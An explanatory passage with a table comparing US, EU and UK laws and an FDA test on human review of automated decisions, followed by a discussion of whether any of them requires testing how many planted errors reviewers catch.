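| Law | When a person reviews | What the organisation must be able to show | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | After an adverse decision, on request | A trained reviewer with authority considered primary evidence | Starts January 1, 2027, but a court order blocks enforcement |
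| California privacy rules | Before the decision, or on appeal | The reviewer understood the output, analysed other information and could change the result | Start January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Before discipline or dismissal | Other evidence corroborated the output | Starts July 1, 2027 |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, or afterwards if an exception applies | A person had a real influence on the decision | In force |
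| UK data protection law | Before the decision, or afterwards on request | Human involvement was meaningful | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While the system is in use | People can understand, override and stop the system | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA's test | Before the clinician acts | The clinician could check the basis of the recommendation | In force |

The FDA's test and most of Article 14 require only that review be possible. The privacy laws and Colorado's Act also require someone to have considered the evidence. SB 947 requires a finding in each case that other evidence supports the output, which is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a check that the output was right about a particular person.

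None of these laws requires an organisation to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. The AI Act comes closest in principle, because it requires effective oversight and requires the maker to test the system, but it doesn't specify how many errors reviewers must find. The EDPS checklist includes testing reviewers with planted errors, but it is voluntary.

An organisation can still collect that evidence, and it may help in a dispute. If a Colorado company had to prove that its reviewers don't default to the system's output, a record that they corrected 26 of 40 planted errors would be more persuasive than 40 signatures. The record would also show that they missed 14, which may be one reason companies don't volunteer for such tests.
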